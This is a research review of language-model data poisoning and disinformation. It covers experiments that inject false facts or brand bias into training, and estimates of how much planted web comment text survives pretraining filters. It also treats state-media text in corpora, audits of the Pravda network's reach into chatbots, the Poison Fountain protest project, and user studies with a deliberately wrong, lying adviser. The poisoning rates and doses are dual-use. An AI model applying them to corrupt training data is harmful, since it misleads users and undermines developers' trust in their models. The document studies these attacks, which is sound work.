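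Even true facts can be hard for a model to use soon after it learns them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models seldom knew beforehand. For example, a model learned that a gene is expressed in embryos and that a drug targets this gene, and then had to name the drug that targets a gene expressed in embryos. The models recalled the separate facts 97–99.8% of the time but answered the combined questions correctly only 5–18% of the time.

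Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal state for the entity in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the combined questions rose to between 18% and 54%. This added no information to the model, so they suggest that training had stored the facts in layers where later reasoning steps couldn't use them. If the same happens with falsehoods, the true capital has an advantage in the game, because the model learned it from varied text during pretraining but learned the injected one from a few sentence templates.

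Falsehoods can affect a wider range of tasks when the false texts are more varied. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 generated documents per false claim, written as news articles, textbooks and papers, together with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model generally used the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, except when the claims flatly contradicted basic knowledge.

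Slocum and colleagues also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly increased the model's use of the claim in answers to indirect ones. Removing contradictions with the false story from a set of poor documents also strengthened the story's effect, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Consistent web pages in many styles might therefore affect decisions more than the five sentence templates in Guess the Capital did. The comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues used far more text per claim and a larger model.

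Even without any false training, a model can also leave a false claim uncorrected during a routine task after correcting the same claim when it stood alone. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, both alone and as part of an ordinary work request that discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone but only 10.0% in the work requests. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%. Depending on the model, 19–90% of the claims it had corrected alone went uncorrected during a task.

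Chen and colleagues used up to ten versions of the request for each claim, so a single request may fail less often than these rates suggest. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words were about as improbable inside a task as outside it, which suggests that the task affected the model's choice of response more than it affected the stored knowledge. So a summary can repeat a falsehood from the user's material even when the model would reject it if asked directly.

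### Why truthful training lowered benchmark scores too

Training on true capitals accounted for most of Qwen3.5-9B's drop in MMLU score. The pattern was the same when Tian and Rizoiu taught the model that the spleen is on the right side of the body instead of the left. The copy trained on this false claim scored 8.0 points below the original model but only 0.2 points below the control copy trained on the truth.

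A likely cause is forgetting. Further training on a narrow set of texts, true or false, changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects. The two spleen models both gave wrong answers to 1,423 questions that the original model had answered correctly, and all four models in the spleen and capital experiments got 440 of these wrong. Training also changed behavior that has little to do with knowledge. The truthful capital model chose answer D on 40.6% of questions, up from 24.2% before training.

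The difference between true and false training was less stable than the initial scores suggest. When each prompt included five worked examples, the model trained on the false capital scored 1.16 points below its control (95% interval 0.66 to 1.65). With another random seed and no examples, it scored 10.4 points above its control because the control had done unusually badly. Neither result is much evidence about the falsehood itself. Only two MMLU questions ask where the spleen is, and the poisoned model got both right, although it favored the false side on all 12 of the researchers' own location questions.

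### From 183 legal actions to 183 arsonists

The bushfire experiment used a falsehood that had already spread online. In a release reprinted in The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020), the New South Wales police reported legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people for 205 bushfire-related offences. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Another 53 faced action for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban, and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match.

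Some reports kept these groups apart, including CNN's *Police in Australia accuse 24 of deliberately setting bushfires amid natural factors* (2020), but others didn't. According to the Australian Press Council, a headline in *The Australian* put the "arson arrest toll" at 183. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) describes posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for starting fires. The posts were viewed thousands of times, and the article rates the claim false. In an analysis for The Conversation, Timothy Graham and Tobias Keller found that about 300 Twitter accounts had pushed the hashtag #ArsonEmergency before genuine users spread the story further.

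The posts all made the same two errors, about the number of people and what the police had done about them. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on the misleading Facebook posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three random seeds for each. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the main text of their paper but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the detailed specification.) The target passages were in the same positions in all three versions. The training data for every model also included true passages about other police action, with the genuine figure of 183, so that number alone couldn't show which posts a model had been trained on.

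The researchers then asked each model 12 questions about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included the false claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral training and three of 36 after corrected training. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the ten questions that did not mention arson. When asked for a public briefing, the models trained on the misleading posts included the claim in seven of nine answers.

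The number of false assertions in 12 answers ranged from two to eight, depending on the seed. The highest count for any control was one in 12.

Only seven of the 15 false assertions gave the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of them. One briefing stated that "13 people were arrested for arson", and others gave 18 or 133.

The corrected posts reduced the claims about arrests, but 18 of 36 answers still gave a wrong number of people charged over deliberate fires, about as many as after the misleading posts. The models often wrote that police had charged 14 people.

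### Separating the number from the wording

To find out which error caused the models to learn the arson story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently. The passages gave either 24 or 183 people, and described either charges for allegedly lighting fires deliberately or arrests for arson. For each combination, they collected 12 answers from three trained models.

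| Number in the passages | Wording | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Alleged charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Alleged charges | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 | 5 |

Models claimed that people had been arrested for arson only when their training passages used the arrest wording, and they did so about equally often with either number. Models trained on the charges wording, which was accurate, described charges in at least half of their answers, while those trained on the arrest wording never did. A model trained on the arrest wording and the correct number could therefore write that police had arrested "24 people" for arson, and checking the number alone would miss the error.

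Answers to the earlier questions about the fires followed the same pattern. The arrest wording led to false assertions in 14 of 36 answers when the passages gave the figure as 24, and in 16 of 36 when they gave it as 183. The charges wording led to none in either case. The two kinds of passage also differed in length, which may have affected the results.

Another test tracked how often models trained on the misleading posts gave the injected number, 183, when asked how many people had been charged. About a quarter of the way through training, 22 of 48 answers were 183. By the end, only three were. But 15 of the 22 had changed to 133, which is also wrong, so a repair team might mistake the drop for a recovery. The researchers also checked each answer against thresholds of 50 and 100, as an operator might if a certain number of charges called for some action. The true number, 24, is below both.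 Over the same period, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people remember the gist of something longer than its exact details. The comparison fits the arrest story better than the threshold decisions. Models trained on neutral text also drifted toward 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96, so much of the inflation in the numbers can't have come from the posts. Models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong decisions. The wording experiment gives a simpler explanation for why the story survived, because the models could learn "arrested for arson" without learning any number.

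All these results come from one set of related claims and one small model. The misleading posts also made up a far larger share of the training data than they would in an ordinary corpus, and the researchers don't suggest that any deployed chatbot learned from such posts. When the researchers put the correct legal categories in the prompt, the claim about arrests disappeared from all 12 answers, although some still gave a wrong number.

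### Further training as a repair

A model can keep repeating a falsehood, and even repeat it more often, after further training on data that doesn't contain it. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the number of answers that began with the injected city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries. In tests on Llama and Gemma, nearly all the false statements remained after training on fresh background text.

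Training on the true statements worked much better for direct answers, but its effect on decisions depended on how the models had been poisoned. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements had replaced all the true ones about 11 countries, shuffling their capitals so that each country got another's. After 2,048 updates on true statements, the models favored the right capital in 96.4–100% of factual comparisons. In the game, they led to the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

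Before the correction, these poisoned models still scored 81–94% in the game. The false statements had changed their direct answers but had done little harm to their decisions, and most of the collapse came during the correction. The result looks more like new damage from retraining a poisoned model than the failure to restore decisions that Tian and Rizoiu describe.

To separate the correction from the effects of training in general, the researchers compared it with the same amount of training on unrelated text, starting from both clean and poisoned models:

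Δ = (poisoned, corrected − poisoned, unrelated) − (clean, corrected − clean, unrelated).

Each term is game accuracy, so a negative Δ means that correction lowered accuracy more in poisoned models than in clean ones. The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points. The smaller difference in the second run implies that its poisoned model also lost a good deal of accuracy after training on unrelated text.

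The falsehood had mostly disappeared from the decisions, with only 25 of 825 boards ending with the injected card. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers were almost unrelated to the question. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Even on questions where the true and injected capitals had the same correct answer, their accuracy was only 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for corrected clean models.

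This failure may be unusual. The researchers had planned nine combinations of model and type of fact, but six failed a preliminary test of the game. Of the other three, only Qwen2.5-1.5B on capitals had clean controls that stayed competent throughout. When the clean controls also broke down, as Llama's did after correction, the researchers couldn't attribute the failure to the earlier poisoning.

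The damage was milder in a separate experiment that kept the true statements alongside the false ones. This is closer to an ordinary corpus, which would rarely contain only false statements about a subject. After correction, clean and poisoned models both favored the right capital in 98.8% of comparisons. The poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and Δ ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so there was no consistent extra loss. However, some clean controls also did badly, and the two experiments differed in other ways, so the results don't prove that keeping the true statements prevented the collapse.

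The poisoning still affected the models after this correction. The true capital's typical lead over the injected one was 4.5–5.1 units in the poisoned models and 12.9–16.8 in the clean ones. A developer who checked only whether the right answer was ahead would have seen no difference between the poisoned and clean models. When explicitly told to use the injected capital, the poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72.

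Putting the fact in the prompt may be safer than training the model again. In a pilot with one corrected model from this experiment, adding the true capital to the prompt raised the number of right decisions from 43 to 55 out of 55, while adding an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. The pilot did not include a corrected clean model for comparison or any of the models whose decisions had collapsed.

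## What has been observed in training corpora and deployed chatbots

Training experiments show how biased text can affect a model when researchers add it to the training data. It is harder to establish whether such text reaches the models people use, because most developers keep their training data secret. Researchers can look for a false text in a public corpus, test whether a model behaves as if it had been trained on that text, or observe a chatbot retrieving the text from the web as it answers. The first and third methods don't show that the model was trained on the text, because a developer may filter out a page that appears in a public corpus, and a chatbot can cite a page published after its model was trained. News reports often call all three cases poisoned training data.

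### How much planted text survives filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much false text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would end up in a pretraining corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(the comment survives text extraction) × *P*(the page passes the filters).

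They sampled 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. Working on stored copies, so that no false text went onto the live web, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers. They then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. For every 100,000 crawled pages, their rates give:

| Stage | Share that survives the stage | Pages left |
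|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. Most of the others would fail for reasons unrelated to the falsehood. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters score whole pages, so a false comment can pass if the article above it is well written.

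Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach that share only by trying every page in the crawl. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, a number that was enough for the gibberish trigger but might do little against a well-documented fact.

The estimate depends on a single set of filters, and the sites' defenses against automated posting could make the real figure lower. It also doesn't apply to other routes, such as planted advertisements, which would almost never reach the corpus because browsers load them with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

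Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Graf and colleagues also trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text poisoned to favor one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model preferred the favored brand in 52.5% of tests when trained without poisoned text, 63.7% when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the poisoned versions still preferred that brand in 53.6–54.6% of tests, compared with 51.3% for the clean version. With only 20 test questions per pair of brands, a gap that small could be due to chance.

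Even the smallest dose for the largest model was about 520,000 tokens, very roughly 10,000 comments about a single pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues' planted comparisons did persist through chatbot training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different data and different later training, so it isn't clear which better predicts what would happen to a false comment in a commercial chatbot.

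### State media in web text

Some governments openly publish large amounts of consistent text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for such text in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

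About 3.1 million of the corpus documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with one of the collections of state text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share rose to between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword, among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the subjects on which the state most wants agreement. Documents about soccer or the weather stayed near the overall rate.

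Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had copied or quoted the rest, so a developer who blocked the official outlets would miss most of the matching documents. Matching shows only that documents share wording, and many of the articles may be accurate reports of meetings. But they still give a model a consistent slant to learn from, because one office wrote the script for many newspapers.

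In languages with less text online, state media can make up a much larger share of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

To test whether commercial models had been trained on the Chinese material, Waight and colleagues collected 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave the models the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases common in the rest of the Chinese corpus. Their training data therefore probably included the text or copies of it. However, a model that can complete a slogan may not repeat its claim when a user asks a question.

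*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, applied a similar test to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The researchers gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

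The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee use in training. That is true, but the failed test doesn't show that Meta's filters removed the pages, because models seldom memorize a page they have seen only once or twice. They could still learn a claim that many such pages make in different words.

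### Answers that change with the language

To test the effect of state text directly, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way in English and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

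The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but less so. This comparison separates the effect of the scripts from that of Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages and was strongest in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

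The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose which was more favorable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

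With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that users had typed into ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Another audit covered 37 countries, each home to over 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. The researchers report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries in their own account on the politics site Good Authority.

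These audits show a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say each of their studies has other possible explanations. Censorship also removes criticism of a government from the text available in a language, so a model might favor that government even if its training data included no scripted articles. The audits don't measure accuracy either, since the English answers may have a slant of their own. The Llama experiment is the strongest part of the case, and the main uncertainty is how closely it resembles the way companies train their models.

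If a model answers questions in Chinese mainly from Chinese documents, the share of relevant documents that repeat a falsehood should be counted separately for each language. A false claim could appear in very few of the English documents but nearly half of the Uyghur ones, and testers who work only in English would miss it.

### A hot-dog ranking that no model had learned

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He had invented everything on it, including the championship that supposedly produced the ranking, and he put himself first. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

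The chatbots had searched the web, found the only page on the subject, and summarized it. The page was less than a day old, so it can't have changed the models' weights, because pretraining takes weeks or months. People often share such demonstrations as proof that anyone can poison a model's training, but this one doesn't show that.

Germain's page was almost the only text that answered this question. If he deleted it, or a search company blocked it, the chatbots would have no answer to repeat.

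### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repost pro-Russian material and are unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network and attributed it in 2024 to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025.

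The network had about 150 domains in early 2025, and The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network's output at about 3.6 million articles. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, up from about 6,000 a day in 2024. The sites carry only material collected from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

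The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy of publishing text for language models instead of human readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the nonprofit's researchers write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so these would be at most 0.002% of it. They could still be a large share of the pages on a story that few other sites cover. DFRLab forecasts that they will skew future models. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so the completion test couldn't show whether any model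 had learned them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first widely cited audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

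Retrieval is a likelier explanation for this than poisoned training, at least in English, although many people took it as proof of poisoning. The headline in Meduza (2025) says that the network flooded training data, but the NewsGuard passage quoted beneath it refers to "retrieved data". By DFRLab's count, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the main English site in November 2024, so that site can't have contributed much through Common Crawl to models tested a few months later. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also run their own crawlers, the network has used other addresses, and the same stories appear in Russian state media.

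### Falsehoods that nobody else has written about

Seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, another audit found much lower figures. On April 22, 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

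The prompts fell into three groups, and the references to Pravda were very unevenly spread over them:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that refer to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five that closely match niche Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Sometimes only the Pravda network has written about such a subject, so a search returns its articles. The researchers argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would have referred to Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts.

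That last step is open to doubt because the two explanations can both be true. A campaign that publishes thousands of stories nobody else covers creates search results in data voids, whether or not it intends to. The findings do count against the stronger claim that the network has changed what chatbots answer about the war in general. But they are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same kind of answer when asked again, so the study in effect tested 13 questions.

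### Why audits get such different rates

| Audit | Questions | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 narratives spread by the network | Answers that repeat the falsehood | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, some broad and some narrow | Answers that support the falsehood | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | The same prompts | Answers that refer to Pravda | 8% |
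| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Queries where chatbots cited Pravda | 2 of 30 |

NDR, a German public broadcaster, ran the last of these tests as part of an investigation of the network's German site. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports that the German site has published over 800,000 articles since June 2023 and that 80% of its sources are Telegram channels. Two citations in 30 queries is 6.7%, but with so few queries the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%. The result is compatible with the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found and gives little evidence of whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

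Much of the gap between the other rates comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues tested the same chatbots on the same day and found no references to Pravda when they asked about widely debunked claims, but a rate of 12.5% for their niche prompts. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and mixing repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as false. The published results list debunked claims separately, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers.

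The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots refer to Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on an ISD audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. According to The Insider, the chatbots referred to Russian sources in 11% of cases after neutral questions, 18% after biased ones and 24% after openly manipulative ones. They did so 28.5% of the time for questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, and 10% of the time or less for questions about war crimes or refugees.

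Language can make an even larger difference. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports on a study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which collected 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. For Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. For Sweden, the figure was 20.9% in Russian and no more than 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali.

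Of the 4,531 citations of such sources, only 44 were to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more often. An audit that searched only for Pravda links would have missed 99% of these citations. But a chatbot can cite the foreign ministry without repeating a falsehood, and a good answer about Russia's position might have to cite it.

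How a chatbot searches the web also affects which sources it cites. Almost all the references to Pravda in Alyukov and colleagues' test came from Copilot. In the NATO study, the share of Russian-language answers about Latvia that cited a hostile source ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's search to 57.5% for Gemini. Each product has its own search system and source rules, so these differences don't show that one model's training data is cleaner than another's.

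Newer audits have the same difficulty. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews (2026) reports that chatbots cited the outlet for claims such as that Ukrainian meat products contain dead soldiers. Jauns.lv's *Eksperti brīdina* adds that more than half of the answers, from five models, rejected the claims or labeled them false. Such bizarre stories probably fall in data voids, so the results describe a worst case rather than an ordinary conversation about Ukraine.

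### Telling training from retrieval

A link to a false page shows that the chatbot found the page. At least 17 of the 21 false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study cited no Pravda page in support, but those falsehoods didn't necessarily come from training. About 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, although nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have drawn on other websites, learned the claims in training, or agreed with the premise of the question.

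Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots invented the false answer, because several gave the same one to the same prompt. This is a reasonable argument against random errors, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots retrieved the answer or learned it in training, since models trained on the same false pages would also give the same answer.

A more direct test would be to ask the same model the same question with web search switched off. If the falsehood disappeared, it probably came from the search, while if it remained, the model's weights would be the most likely source. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions because they wanted to see what users see, which rules out this comparison. For an open model, researchers can also run the completion tests that DFRLab used, or search the training corpus if the developer has published it.

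Even a test without web search can mislead, because a company can add rules that replace a model's answer. Centrum.cz reports that the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked several chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, supported the Kremlin's version in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the time in English. In one case it began with a true answer about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the true account, so the refusal came from a control added on top of it.

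The Chinese model DeepSeek answered the same seven questions accurately in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in two of its Russian answers (29%). This fits the language effect that Waight and colleagues describe, but the test can't show whether the terms came from training data, retrieval or later fine-tuning.

Chatbots are now the declared or suspected target of other campaigns. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) describes leaked documents about a fake German Wikipedia with more than 200,000 pages, built by an organization that works for the Kremlin. The Columbia Journalism Review column *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank with Israeli funding whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days. The column warns that text a chatbot fetches later becomes part of its training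 data, which can happen but isn't automatic. Neither account measures an effect on a trained model.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people publish false text to make language models less reliable, not to make anyone believe a particular claim. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that asks website owners to help feed corrupted material, including code with subtle errors, to the programs that collect training data. Its organizers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it.

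There seems to be no published evidence that this text has changed any model. To show an effect, someone would have to find the text in a training corpus after filtering, and then compare a model trained on it with a matched control. The number of participating websites or downloads measures only how much text the project has offered.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence about whether to expect an effect. Code with small mistakes can look normal, so a quality filter might let it through, as Graf and colleagues' filters did with planted comments. But if the mistakes vary from sample to sample, they are random errors, which Krestnikov's models partly filtered out. The corrupted code would also compete with an enormous amount of working code on the same problems.

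A group that repeated one false answer to an obscure question would have a better chance of changing the model's answer to that question, but would barely affect the model as a whole. Protesters who want people to trust language models less may not need to change a model at all, since news of the attempt could give users a reason to doubt even answers that the false text did not affect.

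## Experiments with users: who notices a consistently wrong assistant

A wrong answer can lower a user's trust in a chatbot only if the user knows or suspects that it is wrong. Researchers have studied when this happens by controlling the errors of the assistants people use. In most of the experiments described here, they told a model to argue for wrong answers, edited its reasoning or scripted its answers in advance. This let them set exactly how often the assistant was wrong, which is much harder with a model trained on poisoned data. None of the experiments used such a model.

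### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, each with two possible answers. Half were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One asks whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). In a trial run, 90 students got an average of 47% right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

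Participants in the main experiments answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text chats. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped. In the first four chats, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant in two of these chats and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth chat it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Participants knew that the adviser might not always be correct.

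Some people would change their answer by chance, without being persuaded. If *c* is a participant's confidence in the original answer, from 0 to 1, the researchers put the probability of such a switch at (1 − *c*)/2. This probability is 0 for someone who is certain and 1/2 for someone with no confidence.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every chat. They had little confidence about the fifth question. Of those whose adviser had been right four times, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose adviser had been right half the time. When the adviser had been wrong all four times, 61% still switched, significantly more than the roughly 40% expected by chance.

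In Experiment 2, another 128 students went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers. The share that switched was 90% for the adviser that had always been right, 88% for the one that had been right half the time, and 89% for the one that had always been wrong.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, so that differences between the groups couldn't explain the result. It also made the adviser's task harder, because the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half the participants had no chat and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons.

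| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers | Difference in points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chat | Yes | 95% | 61% | 34 (17 to 51) |
| 2, chat | No | 90% | 89% | 1 (−12 to 15) |
| 3, chat | Yes | 67% | 21% | 46 (29 to 63) |
| 3, chat | No | 38% | 48% | −10 (−30 to 10) |
| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | 6% | 19 (5 to 33) |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | 16% | 3 (−11 to 17) |

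The intervals are simple estimates from the percentages and group sizes, and for Experiment 3 they assume equal groups.

An adviser's record had a large effect on whether people followed its advice when they received feedback, but neither experiment found any effect without feedback. In Experiment 3, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of participants without feedback and the consistently right one 38%, a gap that could easily be chance. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest loss of influence after four errors. The difference between the feedback conditions is much more certain (*p* < 0.001 in Experiment 3).

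Jones and colleagues had expected people to notice unreliable advice even without feedback, as participants in some earlier studies with human advisers had done. Participants in those studies often had to estimate numbers, such as the year of a historical event, and a wild guess can reveal an adviser's ignorance. A choice between two answers gives fewer clues. A chatbot can also give plausible reasons for a weak answer.

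### A good record can make one false answer more convincing

The 67% of participants in Experiment 3 who followed their adviser all gave up a correct answer for a false one. The adviser had been right on the first four questions, with confirmation each time, but was wrong on the fifth. Of the groups in these experiments, this one most resembles the users of a model that is generally accurate but has learned a falsehood about one topic.

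Without feedback, an adviser with the same perfect record persuaded only 38%. So seeing proof that the adviser was right on other questions seems to have made people more likely to accept its one false answer. This comparison was not among the planned tests, and each group had only about 50 people. But the result makes sense, since someone who has checked a chatbot's answers on several subjects has good reason to believe the next one. Checks on unaffected topics can't reveal the falsehood and may make the user less likely to suspect it.

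A good record may not add much to the trust people start with. In Experiment 4, which also gave feedback, participants adopted an AI adviser's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first chat, before it had any record. In the last chat, after four correct answers, the figure was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a comparison that better accounted for how often the adviser was right in these disagreements, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (*p* = 0.041). Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems tends to start high and fall when people see evidence of errors.

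### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

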